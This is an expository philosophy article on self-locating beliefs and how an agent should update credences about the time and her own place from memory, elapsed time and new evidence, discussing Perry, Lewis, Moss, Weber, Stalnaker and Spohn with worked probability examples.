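# Updating Beliefs About One's Own Situation from Memory and New Evidence

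## Beliefs about one's own place and time, and why standard updating fails

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is, such as "It is Monday", "I am in the kitchen" and "my train leaves in ten minutes". Unlike the belief that lead has atomic number 82, they can go from true to false just because time passes. Philosophers have discussed them at length since the 1960s, mostly to work out what exactly a person who holds such a belief believes. Formal epistemologists, who study rational belief with the mathematics of probability, also ask how someone should revise these beliefs as time passes and new information comes in.

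The standard rule for revising beliefs gives bad answers, and sometimes no answer, when the beliefs are about one's own place and time. In a 2012 paper called "Updating as Communication", the philosopher Sarah Moss proposed a repair: an agent can treat her earlier self rather like another person who is telling her something, and work out her present beliefs from that message and what she has learned since. There are several rival repairs, and their purpose is clear only once one knows how the standard rule works and where it fails.

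### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Credence 1 in a proposition is certainty that it is true, credence 0 is certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is an even split. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. To believe the proposition is to think that the actual world is in that set. Christopher Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, compares possible worlds to maps. The tallest mountain is in Asia on one map and in North America on another, and an agent spreads her confidence over the maps.

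Suppose Ana wonders whether it rained in her home town last Wednesday, and whether the football match there went ahead. She sorts the possible worlds into four groups and gives each group a credence:

| | No match | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in rain is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Then a friend tells her that there was no match. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, she drops the worlds that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest in proportion. She therefore drops the right-hand column. The left-hand column adds up to 0.4, so she divides each of its entries by 0.4 and gets 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for dry. Rain is still three times as likely as dry within that column.

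In symbols, with P for her old credences, A for the proposition in question and E for the evidence, her new credence in A is

P(A | E) = P(A & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) > 0.

*Superconditioning* (2024) sets out this formula and a second version of the rule, which covers a list of mutually exclusive findings in advance. Ana's list has two items. If she learns there was no match, her credence in rain goes to 0.75, and if she learns there was one, it goes to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. Meacham's statement of the rule adds two conditions that matter below: E has to be the agent's total new evidence, and the conditional credence has to be defined.

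### The shopper, the professor and the two gods

Nothing in Ana's table depends on who she is or what day it is for her. That is fine for beliefs about last Wednesday's weather, but in 1979 John Perry and David Lewis each argued that such a table leaves out something essential to other beliefs.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes his best-known case in the first person. He saw a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and followed it with his cart, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Then he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

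A change of belief explains why Perry stopped, but it is hard to say which change. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief doesn't explain it. Nor does "John Perry is making a mess", since Perry could believe that without realising that he is John Perry. The explanation would also need "and I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. Longer descriptions fail too. Perry tries "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", and points out that he might have shaved and gone to a different shop, and forgotten both. His belief that the person fitting that description was making a mess would then be false, even though his belief that he himself was making a mess was true.

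Pointing at the culprit does not help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees himself without realizing it. He believes that the man in the mirror is making a mess. This belief is true and is about Perry himself, but he speeds up to catch the man.

Perry's second case matters more for updating because it is about time. A professor wants to be punctual for a department meeting and believes, correctly, that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He believed all along that the meeting begins at noon, so that belief cannot explain why he moved when he did. He moved because he came to believe that the meeting begins now.

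Lewis imagines two gods who inhabit the same possible world. Each knows exactly which world it is, and so knows every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis thinks this is possible. Perhaps each god sees every part of the world equally well, and so cannot tell where he is seeing it from. If the case is possible, someone can know which world is actual and still have something left to learn. Robert Stalnaker disputes that the gods know every proposition, and his reply is relevant to the question of what one self can pass on to another.

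Readers may well distrust intuitions about omniscient gods, but arguments from ignorance need such odd cases. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum explain why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). In ordinary life, people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, so learning a plain fact about whoever fits it removes their ignorance. Arguments from differences in behaviour can use everyday cases. In another of Perry's examples, two hikers both believe that a bear is attacking the first of them. The first curls up into a ball and the second runs for help, though they agree about every relevant feature of the world.

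Clas Weber's *Being at the Centre* changes the story of the two gods so that each finds out which god he is, leaving no ignorance to explain. But if the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, the two gods' beliefs still have the same content, the set whose only member is their world. One god believes he is on the tallest mountain and the other believes he is on the coldest, and sets of worlds cannot represent that difference.

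### Centred worlds

Lewis's remedy is to distinguish possibilities more finely, using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with an individual and a time in it, often written as a triple ⟨world, time, individual⟩. The possible world is like a map, and the individual and time are like a "you are here" arrow on it.

In the gods' case there is one possible world w, but at any given time t there are two centred worlds to choose between, ⟨w, t, manna god⟩ and ⟨w, t, thunderbolt god⟩. "I live on the tallest mountain" is true at the first and false at the second. It is a *de se*, or self-locating, proposition, because its truth depends on who or when one is. "It is raining" is also de se. A *de dicto* proposition, such as "It rains in Leeds on 7 March 2031", is about the world alone and has the same truth value for everyone in it at every time. Both kinds of proposition are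 sets of centred worlds, but a de dicto one contains either all or none of the centred worlds that belong to a given possible world.

The wording of a belief doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Weber's example is the belief that the enemy is approaching, which contains no "I" or "now" but is true at some times and false at others. Writers also use the terms differently. Lewis counts de dicto beliefs as a special case of de se ones, because on his view, believing that it rains in Leeds on that date is ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Meacham calls the remaining de se beliefs, which no set of possible worlds can capture, "irreducibly de se", and these are the ones that cause problems for updating.

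Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and Ofra Magidor, deny that there is any irreducibly de se content. Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts this position with his own in *The tyranny of the objective*. Perry also holds that people believe ordinary propositions, but he locates the difference in the state by which a person believes them, so the professor believes one thing about noon in two different ways.

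The updating problem arises however this dispute is resolved. Meacham argues that a theory is too coarse to describe the cases if it cannot represent the belief that the world is exactly like w and that one is individual i at time t. Any theory that can represent this belief can also translate everything about centred worlds into its own terms.

### Why a certainty never comes down

When credences range over centred worlds instead of possible worlds, conditionalization still handles some changes of belief but not others. Lewis asked in 1979 what happens to decision theory if all attitudes are de se, and answered "very little", though he took some of this back in a 1996 footnote. He was right about some cases. When Perry realises that he is the messy shopper, his credence in "I am the messy shopper" jumps from a low value to 1, and conditionalizing on that proposition produces this jump. But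 conditionalization fails if that credence later has to fall, because it cannot lower a credence of 1.

Take an agent who looks at a clock that she trusts completely and becomes certain that it is 3:00. Call that proposition T.

1. Since P(T) = 1, the centred worlds outside T have a total credence of 0.
2. She now learns some E, and it can be anything with P(E) > 0. All of E's credence lies inside T, so P(T & E) = P(E).
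3. Her new credence in T is P(T & E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.
4. Her new credences again give T the value 1, so the argument applies to the next piece of evidence, and to every one after that.

At midnight, and even a year later, she is still certain that it is 3:00. A credence of 0 can't change either. "It is 3:05" had credence 0 when she looked at the clock, so P(3:05 & E) = 0 for every E, and its credence stays at 0. If she sees the clock show 3:05 and tries to conditionalize on "It is 3:05", she has to divide by zero, and the rule gives her no new credences. Likewise, if Perry's professor is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon, conditionalization will never lead him to believe that it is noon and time for his meeting.

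For de dicto propositions, this permanence is not a defect of conditionalization, because their truth does not change over time. The atomic number of lead stays the same, so a chemist who has become certain of it has no reason to become less certain merely because time has passed.

Two possible fixes both fail. The first is a more flexible rule, which Richard Jeffrey devised in 1965 for experiences that change an agent's credences without making her certain of anything new. She assigns new credences to a list of exclusive possibilities and keeps her credences conditional on each of them unchanged. But if T started with credence 1, it also had credence 1 conditional on every possibility on the list that had nonzero credence. Her new credence in T is a weighted average of those conditional credences, so it is still 1. Namjoong Kim showed in 2009, as Egan and Titelbaum report in the Stanford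 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Jeffrey's rule fails for centred propositions as badly as conditionalization does.

The other response is that nobody is ever completely certain of the time. This removes some of the zero credences, but conditionalization can still give badly wrong results. Suppose Ana's watch reads 3:00. She has credence 0.9 that it is right and 0.1 that it is half an hour slow. She puts the watch away, and half an hour later she passes a station clock she trusts, which shows 3:30.

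| | Watch right | Watch half an hour slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's credence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Time when she looks at the watch | 3:00 | 3:30 |
| Time when she passes the station | 3:30 | 4:00 |

If she conditionalizes her old credences on "It is 3:30", she becomes certain that her watch is slow, because when she had those credences, it was 3:30 only if the watch was slow. She should instead conclude from the station clock that her watch was right, since it would be 4:00 by now if the watch were slow.

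She has left out part of her evidence, which is that she put the watch away half an hour ago, and the rule requires her to use her total evidence. But while she was looking at the watch, she was certain that she had not put it away half an hour earlier, so including this evidence makes her divide by zero again.

### Going out of date and being wrong

Ana could have two reasons to give up the belief that it is 3:00. The belief may have been a mistake from the start, because her watch was slow. She should then also revise whatever she based on it, such as her belief that she had time to catch the 3:15 train. Alternatively, the belief may have been true when she formed it and since gone out of date. Then she has no mistake to correct, and she should go on believing that it was 3:00 when she looked. Conditionalization can correct a mistaken belief, as long as she was not certain of it, but it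 has no way to handle a belief that has gone out of date. In the station case, it treats the passing of half an hour as evidence of a mistake.

Perry describes how the second kind of change normally goes. As time passes, he moves from the state he would express with "The meeting will begin" to the one for "The meeting is beginning" and then to the one for "The meeting has begun", while believing the same thing about noon throughout. This adjustment depends on his noticing that time has passed. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in Washington Irving's story, doesn't notice, so he wakes in the same belief states he fell asleep in. Those states now give him a new set of mostly false beliefs, such as that he is a young man. He has these false beliefs because he failed to allow for the time that had passed, not because he weighed evidence badly.

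A repair therefore has to handle three inputs. The first is what the agent remembers from earlier. Ana remembers that her watch read 3:00 and that she mostly trusted it. The second is how much time has passed since then, which she may well be unsure about. Rip Van Winkle remembered plenty but was wrong about how long he had slept. The third is new evidence, which for Ana is the station clock.

Wolfgang Schwarz writes in *Belief update* that philosophers widely agree that conditionalization is not an adequate norm for self-locating beliefs, but have not agreed on what should replace it. He adds that many philosophers think that no rule connects earlier self-locating beliefs to later ones, and that the agent's present evidence determines what the agent should believe. Most proposals for a new rule date from about 2008 onwards. Much of the interest that led to them came from Adam Elga's 2000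 paper on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing which day it is.

Moss keeps conditionalization but adds a step before it. The agent first forms a provisional credence based only on what she recalls of her earlier self and her sense of how much time has passed. She then conditionalizes that credence on what she has newly learned. If Ana has kept good track of the half hour, the first step moves her two possibilities forward to 3:30 and 4:00, and conditionalizing on the station clock's reading then rules out the possibility that her watch is slow.

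## What an earlier belief passes on to a later self

Ana can't still believe "it is 3:00" when she gets to the station, and yesterday's belief "it is Monday" is false today. But someone who knew yesterday that it was Monday can normally know today that it is Tuesday, so something useful must carry over. Moss proposes that a de dicto proposition carries over, which the later self uses to work out a new self-locating belief.

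### Proxy propositions

Moss claims that every de se belief has a proxy proposition, which is a de dicto proposition that the believer is certain has the same truth value. Suppose Ana drops her blue cup, and it breaks just as she reads 3:00 on her watch. As before, her credence that it is 3:00 is 0.9. But she is certain that the cup is breaking now, so she is certain that "it is 3:00" is true if and only if the cup breaks at 3:00. The proposition about the cup is de dicto, so its truth value is the same half an hour later.

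Her credence carries across to the proxy. Call the de se proposition D and its proxy D\*. Since she is certain that they agree, she gives no credence to one being true without the other, so

P(D) = P(D & D\*) = P(D\*).

She therefore has credence 0.9 that the cup breaks at 3:00. On her way to the station she should drop "it is 3:00", but she can keep her 0.9 credence about the cup until she sees the station clock.

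This claim is weaker than the one Perry attacked. He argued that no description of himself could replace "I" in explaining why he stopped chasing the trail of sugar. For a proxy, the believer only has to be certain that it has the same truth value as the de se belief. The proxy does not have to mean the same thing or explain anyone's behaviour.

One might object that they can obviously disagree. At 3:00 Ana can imagine that it is 5:00 and that the cup broke at 3:00, which makes D false and D\* true. Moss distinguishes two ways of imagining at 3:00 that it is 5:00. You can imagine that two hours have passed, or you can imagine that your watch is wrong. They have different effects on Ana's two propositions:

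| What Ana imagines at 3:00 | "It is 3:00" | "The cup breaks at 3:00" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours have passed since the cup broke | False | True |
| Her watch is wrong, and the cup is breaking at 5:00 | False | False |

Only the second row describes something that could be true at the moment she is imagining it, since she is certain that the cup is breaking now. A proxy has to match the de se belief across the possibilities that the believer leaves open at the time, and this one does. The first row describes her later situation, when the two propositions differ in truth value. This difference makes the proxy useful, because she can give up "it is 3:00" without concluding that she misread the time.

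### From the queue to the calendar

Moss models this kind of recall on conversation. In the simplest account, which she calls the package delivery model, the hearer comes to believe what the speaker believed. This works for "lead has atomic number 82", but Weber shows in *Centered Communication* how it fails for self-locating beliefs. If A tells B "I have Groat's disease" and B adopts the content of A's belief, understood as a set of centred worlds, then B comes to believe that B has Groat's disease.

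In Moss's own example, two people are standing in a queue. You tell me that you are fourth in line. I don't conclude that I am fourth. I learn from you that you are fourth, I already know that I am just behind you, and I conclude that I am fifth. Memory works in the same way on her account:

| | Queue | Calendar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original belief | Yours: "I am fourth" | Yesterday's: "It is the fourth" |
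| What carries over | You are fourth | It was the fourth |
| What the recipient adds | I am just behind you | One day has passed |
| Conclusion | I am fifth | It is the fifth |

"It was the fourth" is also self-locating, because it is in the past tense. Its de dicto part is a claim about a particular day, for instance that the day Ana's cup broke is the fourth. Ana's belief that this day was yesterday is separate, and comes from her sense of how much time has passed.

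Ana needs this further belief because she might know for certain that her cup broke on the fourth and still have no idea what today's date is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar gap in Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can learn that the bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading Lingens's biography is in that library. He can work out from this where he is only if he also believes that he himself is that man.

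Once someone has some centred information, though, uncentred information can give her more centred information. Weber gives a schematic case of a person who thinks she is either x1 at time t1 in world w1, or x2 at time t2 in world w2. If she learns that w1 is not the actual world, which is a fact only about the world, she also learns that she is x2 and that the time is t2. Suppose Ana has been ill in bed and thinks she has slept through either one night, in which case it is the fifth, or two, in which case it is the sixth. If she then reads in a nurse's notes that she slept through two nights, she can conclude that it is the sixth.

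Schwarz objects that remembering is unlike hearing someone's testimony. This objection matters most when deciding which self should judge how much time has passed. The queue example also leaves open whether the proxy always contains enough to be worth carrying forward.

### How much a proxy has to say

The definition of a proxy is too easy to satisfy when beliefs are held with certainty. Suppose Ana is certain that it is Monday and that lead has atomic number 82. Then she is certain that the two propositions have the same truth value, so the one about lead counts as a proxy for "it is Monday". But remembering lead's atomic number tomorrow will not help her work out what day it is.

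A more natural choice of proxy can be just as unhelpful. If Ana is certain that today is 7 March 2031, the proposition that 7 March 2031 is a Monday is a proxy for "it is Monday". But anyone with a calendar can look that up. Tomorrow she will need a link between the day she remembers and its place in the week, such as the proposition that the day her blue cup broke is a Monday. So the analogy with conversation works only if the proxy picks out the earlier time in a way that the later self can connect with her memory.

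Weber doubts that there is a systematic way to find an uncentred proxy for each self-locating belief. For instance, a speaker who says "I have Groat's disease" may not know her own name, and so may not believe that the person with that name has the disease. He then looks for an uncentred content for "It is noon", said to someone who doesn't know the time. A natural candidate is that the remark itself occurs at noon. The hearer perceives that the remark is occurring now, and so concludes that it is noon now.

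It is hard to say how the content identifies the remark. It can't be by the remark's position in space and time, because the hearer is trying to find out the time. It can't be by the remark's audible features either. If "It is noon" meant that a remark with these features occurs at noon, someone who said it at 11:00 would be saying something true whenever an identical-sounding remark occurred at noon. Weber then names the remark Hans, so that the content is that Hans occurs at noon. But the hearer may be unable to tell Hans from Franz, a different remark that sounds the same. On the usual possible-worlds account of content, believing something about Hans in particular would also require true beliefs about Hans's essential properties, which hearers rarely have.

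Similar difficulties arise with memory. If Ana starts every working day with the same coffee at the same desk, "the day that starts with coffee at this desk" doesn't single out the day she remembers. If she thinks of the present as "this moment", she does single it out, but a week later she may not know which moment that was. Demonstratives such as "this moment" are nearly always available, but they are easier to lose track of than descriptions, which may fit several occasions.

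A defender of the uncentred approach could reply that the hearer's causal contact with the remark is enough for her to have beliefs about Hans, even if she couldn't tell Hans from Franz. Weber finds this unattractive, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the approach, and he allows that uncentred content may, all things considered, be "a bullet worth biting". The reply seems at least as good for memory, since Ana's memory of the broken cup comes from one particular event even if she couldn't tell that event from a similar one.

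### Whether the two gods refute the claim

Lewis's two gods, who know every de dicto truth but not which god they are, seem to be a counterexample. Suppose the manna god gives credence 0.5 to "I live on the tallest mountain". He is certain whether each de dicto proposition is true or false, so his credence in each is 1 or 0. A proxy must have the same credence as the de se proposition it stands for, so his belief has no proxy.

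Stalnaker answers that there could not be such gods. On his view, if you don't know who or where you are, there is always some ordinary proposition whose truth value you don't know either. Ordinary cases make this plausible. Suppose Ana wakes in the dark and can't tell whether it is two o'clock or four. She is uncertain about the world as well as her place in time, because she doesn't know whether her one waking that night happens at two or at four.

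*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states the formal condition behind this view. Among the centred worlds that a person leaves open, no possible world may appear twice with different centres. Anyone unsure about her centre must therefore also be unsure about her world. The paper models Lingens this way. He leaves open that he is Lingens in the actual world, and also that he is Perry in another world, but not that he is Perry in the actual world.

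This condition is exactly what the proxy claim needs. Take any de se proposition D and someone who meets the condition.

1. For each possible world that she leaves open, there is only one centre that she thinks she might occupy in it.
2. Let D\* be the set of those worlds in which D is true at that centre.
3. D\* is a set of possible worlds, so it is de dicto. At every centred world she leaves open, D is true if and only if D\* is.
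4. So she is certain that D and D\* have the same truth value, and D\* is a proxy for D.

The reverse holds too. If she gives some credence to each of two centres in the same world, no de dicto proposition can serve as a proxy for the proposition that she is at the first centre. That proposition is true at the first centre and false at the second, while a de dicto proposition has the same truth value at every centre in a world. Someone who accepts Moss's claim for all possible agents must therefore accept Stalnaker's view of the gods, or something very close to it.

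Weber explains in *Being at the Centre* how philosophers on Stalnaker's side can account for a god who doesn't know where he lives. They can use two worlds that differ only in which individual plays which role. In one, this god lives on the tallest mountain and that god on the coldest, and in the other they have swapped places. A god who doesn't know which mountain is his doesn't know which of these two worlds is actual, so he isn't omniscient about de dicto matters after all.

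Philosophers call such differences haecceitistic, and some doubt that there are any. Weber argues that this approach implies that every person is always certain, of herself, that she is that very individual, and of the present time t, that it is now t. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Ana can be certain that it is now t without knowing whether t is two o'clock or four. But it does mean that everything she is unsure about concerns the features of t, not which time is present.

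*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* finds it intuitively plausible that the gods are impossible, but raises a different problem. Adding a simple account of sentences such as "Lingens knows that Lingens is hungry" to Stalnaker's models breaks principles he accepts, including that someone who knows something knows that she knows it. A simple version even breaks the schema "if S knows that p, then p". These failures disappear in a language whose only word for a person is "I", so they seem to come from how names and "I" interact in reports of belief. They don't obviously count against the condition Moss needs.

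Moss uses Stalnaker's answer to defend the general claim, but if there could be agents like the gods, she can instead restrict the claim to agents who can have the required de dicto thoughts. The restriction matters little in everyday cases, because people perceive things from a particular place and can nearly always single out the present moment somehow. Weber's explanation of why nobody can simply tell the gods where they live also supports the restriction. Since the gods have no particular viewpoint, one who knew that somebody had said "you live on the tallest mountain" still couldn't tell whether the speaker was addressing him. The restriction is a more serious limitation if the procedure is meant to cover every rational agent, because the procedure then gives no guidance to the agents it leaves out.

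### Keeping the remembered content centred

Weber's own model of conversation, which he calls the Recentering model, doesn't need proxies. The speaker expresses exactly what she believes, including centred content such as "It is noon", and the hearer converts it.

1. B hears the remark.
2. B believes that its content is true of the speaker, so the speaker is at a time that is noon.
3. B believes that the speaker is speaking now.
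4. B concludes that it is noon now.

The conversion works even if the hearer has only a very rough idea of how she is related to the speaker. In another of Weber's examples, A and B are walking through a minefield in fog, and A calls out "There is a mine over here". B doesn't know exactly where A is, but she can hear that A is nearby, so she learns that there is a mine nearby. A hearer always knows at least one relation, that the speaker is whoever produced the words she is hearing.

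Weber writes about speakers and hearers, and for updating beliefs over time he only refers the reader to Meacham and Schwarz. But his model extends naturally to memory. Ana recalls the belief "it is the fourth" just as she held it. She takes it to be true of the time she is recalling, judges that this time was yesterday, and concludes that today is the fifth. The relation she is guaranteed to have to the earlier time is that she is now recalling it. She couldn't have described that time this way when she formed the belief, but she didn't need to, because only her later self uses the description.

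The arithmetic is the same as in Moss's version, and for ordinary people the two versions should give the same credences. They differ for an agent without proxies. Suppose the manna god has picked up a hint that raises his credence in "I live on the tallest mountain" to 0.8. If he carries forward only his de dicto credences, which are all ones and zeros, he loses the 0.8. If he can recall the centred belief and knows that he hasn't moved, he can keep it. So a centred account of memory covers cases that Moss's fallback does not. Whether an account needs to cover those cases depends on whether Stalnaker is right that they are impossible.

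Weber's account of disagreement also helps distinguish changing one's mind from having a belief go out of date. If A says "I have Groat's disease" and B replies "I don't have Groat's disease", they are not disagreeing, although the centred contents of their remarks are incompatible. Weber proposes comparing what one person would believe on accepting each remark. A would believe that she has the disease and that B doesn't, which is consistent. The same test applies to one person's beliefs on different days. Suppose Ana thought yesterday "it is the fourth" and thinks today "it is not the fourth". From today's point of view, these amount to "yesterday was the fourth" and "today is not", which are compatible, so her earlier belief has only gone out of date. If she thinks today that yesterday was not the fourth, that conflicts with yesterday's belief, and she has changed her mind.

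### First-person propositions without centres

In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) argue that the contents of belief are uncentred, and their main argument is about agreement. On Lewis's view, Hume's belief that he is Hume has the same content as the belief of Heimson, a madman who also thinks he is Hume. But they can't agree, because Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. So on a centred view, agreeing with someone has to be more complicated than believing the same content.

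Caie and Ninan prove that, given a few modest assumptions, no account of agreement can rescue the centred view completely. Suppose Lingens knows that he is Lingens but doesn't know whether he is talking to Lauben or to Harold. The speaker, who is in fact Lauben, says, "I am tired." To agree with him, Lingens needs a belief that would be true of Lingens in exactly the worlds where Lauben is tired, if the speaker is Lauben, or in exactly the worlds where Harold is tired, if the speaker is Harold. These are different sets of worlds, so Lingens can't know of any single belief that it would put him in agreement with the speaker. Yet it seems easy to tell someone that you are tired even if they don't know who you are.

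Their centres contain no times, but the same argument applies with days in place of people. Suppose Ana knows that today is Wednesday and remembers thinking "it is raining", but doesn't know whether she had the thought on Monday or Tuesday. Then she can't identify any centred belief that she knows would agree with the earlier one.

This seems less damaging for memory than for conversation. Ana can still believe that it was raining on the day she is remembering, and this is true if and only if her earlier belief was. She needs the information in that earlier belief to update her credences, but it isn't clear that she also needs to agree with her earlier self in Caie and Ninan's strict sense. An uncentred account also has difficulty with the example. If her earlier belief was that it rains on Monday, she would agree with it by believing the same thing now, but she doesn't know whether she believed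 that or that it rains on Tuesday.

Caie and Ninan offer two accounts of what a first-person belief is if its content is uncentred. On the simpler one, Ana's first-person belief that she is tired is just the belief that Ana is tired. This awkwardly implies that nobody can fail to know who she is, since "Ana is Ana" is a trivial truth that Ana can't help believing. Applied to times, the account would imply that nobody can fail to know, of the present time, that it is present. Weber draws a similar consequence from Stalnaker's approach.

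They prefer an account with additional propositions. For each person there is a first-person way of picking someone out, and there are propositions that the individual it picks out is Hume, that it is Heimson, and so on. These propositions don't follow from the ordinary facts about the world, so a god could know all the ordinary facts and still not know which god he is. He would then be ignorant of one of the additional propositions. Every de se belief has its proxy on this account, even for Lewis's gods, because the account adds facts to the world for propositions to be about.

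If we give days the same treatment as people, remembering "it is the fourth" becomes much like remembering the atomic number of lead. Yesterday Ana believed that the day picked out by yesterday's "today" is the fourth, and she can go on believing that. Caie and Ninan require that two people's first-person propositions can't both identify them with the same individual, and the corresponding rule for days is that two days can't both be the fourth. So once Ana realises that a new day has begun, she can infer from the belief she has kept that it is no longer the fourth. To conclude that it is the fifth, she still needs to know that only one day has passed.

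## Step one: a credence from recall and elapsed time

If Ana remembers "it is the fourth" and knows that one day has passed, she can work out the date without any probabilities. She needs probabilities if she was unsure of the date then or has since lost count of the days. The first step of Moss's procedure gives her a provisional credence based only on recall and her sense of elapsed time. Moss calls this credence "hypothetical" and compares the believer's situation to being in a black box, where no news arrives from outside.

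Moss had worked out both steps before her 2012 paper. In her MIT doctoral thesis, *Constraining credences* (2009), she presents them as an account of how past credences should constrain present ones.

### Recalling a credence

Moss illustrates the step with a slow clock. Suppose Ana looks at a clock that reads 2:00. She knows the clock may be an hour slow, so she has credence 0.8 that it is 2:00 and 0.2 that it is 3:00 (the numbers are added here). A few minutes later, she can no longer see the clock and wonders what time it is.

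If she could recall only her past certainties, she would know that she looked at the clock at either 2:00 or 3:00, but would have no reason to favour 2:00. If she instead recalled only what she had mostly believed, she would start from the outright belief that it was 2:00 and lose her doubts about the clock. If she treated that belief as certain, she could never come to believe that the clock was slow by conditionalizing on later evidence.

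So Ana must also take from memory how confident she was. Moss's account therefore treats recall as a source of constraints on credence. Here, Ana's credence that she looked at the clock at 2:00 should be 0.8. She can still believe that proposition because it is a proxy for her earlier belief "it is 2:00". A constraint can also relate two propositions. When Ana was wondering about last Wednesday's weather, she thought that if there was no match, rain was three times as likely as dry weather. She can carry this ratio forward even though it isn't a belief that anything in particular happened.

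Recall is less like conversation in this respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we usually think of a remark as giving the hearer a single new belief, from which she works out others. But a person inherits many beliefs at once from herself a moment ago. Ana can recall her 0.8 without putting it into words, along with her credences about the weather and the football.

Her memory may also be vague. If she recalls only that she thought 2:00 was more likely than 3:00, she knows that her credence in 2:00 was above 0.5 but not its exact value. The calculation below needs exact earlier credences, so it would give her only a range of answers.

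### The formula

Moss says that two things completely determine the provisional credence. One is the earlier self's credences in de dicto propositions, which settle how much credence each of those propositions gets now. The other is the later self's credences about how she is related to her earlier self, conditional on each de dicto proposition. These settle how to divide each proposition's share among the times it might now be. Moss gives the rule in prose, and the following notation is a reconstruction of it:

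H(w, t) = Cr_old(w) × P_now(t | w)

- w is a possible world, described in as much detail as the earlier self's credences distinguished.
- t is a time in w that might be the present. The individual is left out because Ana knows who she is.
- Cr_old(w) is the earlier self's credence that w is the actual world.
- P_now(t | w) is the later self's credence that it is now t, on the supposition that w is actual. She judges this by her sense of how much time has passed since the moment she recalls.
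- H(w, t) is her provisional credence that w is actual and that it is now t.

In the clock case, suppose Ana thinks that if it was 2:00 when she looked, four minutes have passed. If it was 3:00, she thinks either five or six minutes have passed, with equal probability.

| Time when she looked | Cr_old(w) | Minutes since then | P_now(t given w) | Time now | H(w, t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
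| 2:00 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 2:04 | 0.8 |
| 3:00 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 3:05 | 0.1 |
| 3:00 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3:06 | 0.1 |

Her credence in "it is 2:04" was 0 when she looked at the clock and is now 0.8. Conditionalization could not have produced this change. But her credence that it was 2:00 when she looked is still 0.8, and the two bottom rows add up to the 0.2 she gave to 3:00.

This holds in general. If w is actual, it must now be some time in w, so the values of P_now(t | w) for a given w add up to 1. Summing H(w, t) over all the times in w therefore gives Cr_old(w). A de dicto proposition is a set of worlds, so its credence also stays the same.

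### Whether the interval can depend on the earlier time

Ana's estimate of the minutes elapsed depends on what time it was when she looked. The example doesn't need a reason for this, but one possibility is that she knows she gets drowsy towards three o'clock, so what feels like four minutes is really five or six.

Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, proposes a similar rule in which the later self's credences about how much time has passed don't depend on what the earlier time was. In his example, someone was unsure whether it was 6 or 7 June, and is now unsure whether one or two days have passed since. It could be 8 June because two days have passed since 6 June or because one day has passed since 7 June, so she adds the probabilities of these two cases. If she was evenly divided on both questions, she gets 0.25 for 7 June,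 0.5 for 8 June and 0.25 for 9 June. Schwarz describes the same operation as dividing the credence of each centred world among later centred worlds in the same possible world.

In the clock case, Ana's overall credences about the interval are 0.8 for four minutes and 0.1 each for five and six. If she applied these regardless of when she had looked, she would get six possible times in place of three:

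| | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She looked at 2:00 | 2:04: 0.64 | 2:05: 0.08 | 2:06: 0.08 |
| She looked at 3:00 | 3:04: 0.16 | 3:05: 0.02 | 3:06: 0.02 |

This gives 3:04 a credence of 0.16, although Ana is certain that more than four minutes have passed if she looked at 3:00. Spohn admits that he has little support for independence, except that he has no idea how the uncertainty from our sense of time could depend on the earlier uncertainty, but Ana's drowsiness is one way it could. His assumption is probably harmless in most cases, but Moss's version works whether or not the two uncertainties are independent, since P_now can give the same intervals for every world if they are.

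### Why de dicto credences stay fixed

The algebra shows that the formula doesn't change de dicto credences, and Spohn's discussion suggests why it shouldn't. Suppose Spohn believes that it is Thursday, and a day later he believes that it is Friday. This change would be rational even if he had kept his eyes and ears shut in between. He would have learned nothing about what the world is like, so he would have no reason to change his mind about it. His own rule also doesn't change credences in what he calls eternal propositions, which are de dicto propositions about what happens when.

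Suppose the step didn't hold Ana's earlier credences about the clock fixed. She might give the full earlier credence of 0.2 to each of 3:05 and 3:06, then rescale so that everything added up to 1. The three possibilities would start at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by 1.2 would give about 0.67 for 2:04 and 0.17 for each of the others. Her credence that the clock was slow would have risen from 0.2 to a third merely because she is less sure how many minutes have passed if it was slow.

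Spohn also discusses a case from Titelbaum in which it is harder to see what should stay fixed. On 4 July, Rip has credence 0.7 that it is raining today. He falls asleep and wakes much later without knowing what day it is. Spohn says that if Rip knew the date on 4 July, he should still have credence 0.7 that it rained on 4 July. He need not have credence 0.7 that it rained "yesterday" or "the day before yesterday", since he may have slept for a week. Those credences depend on how long he thinks he slept.

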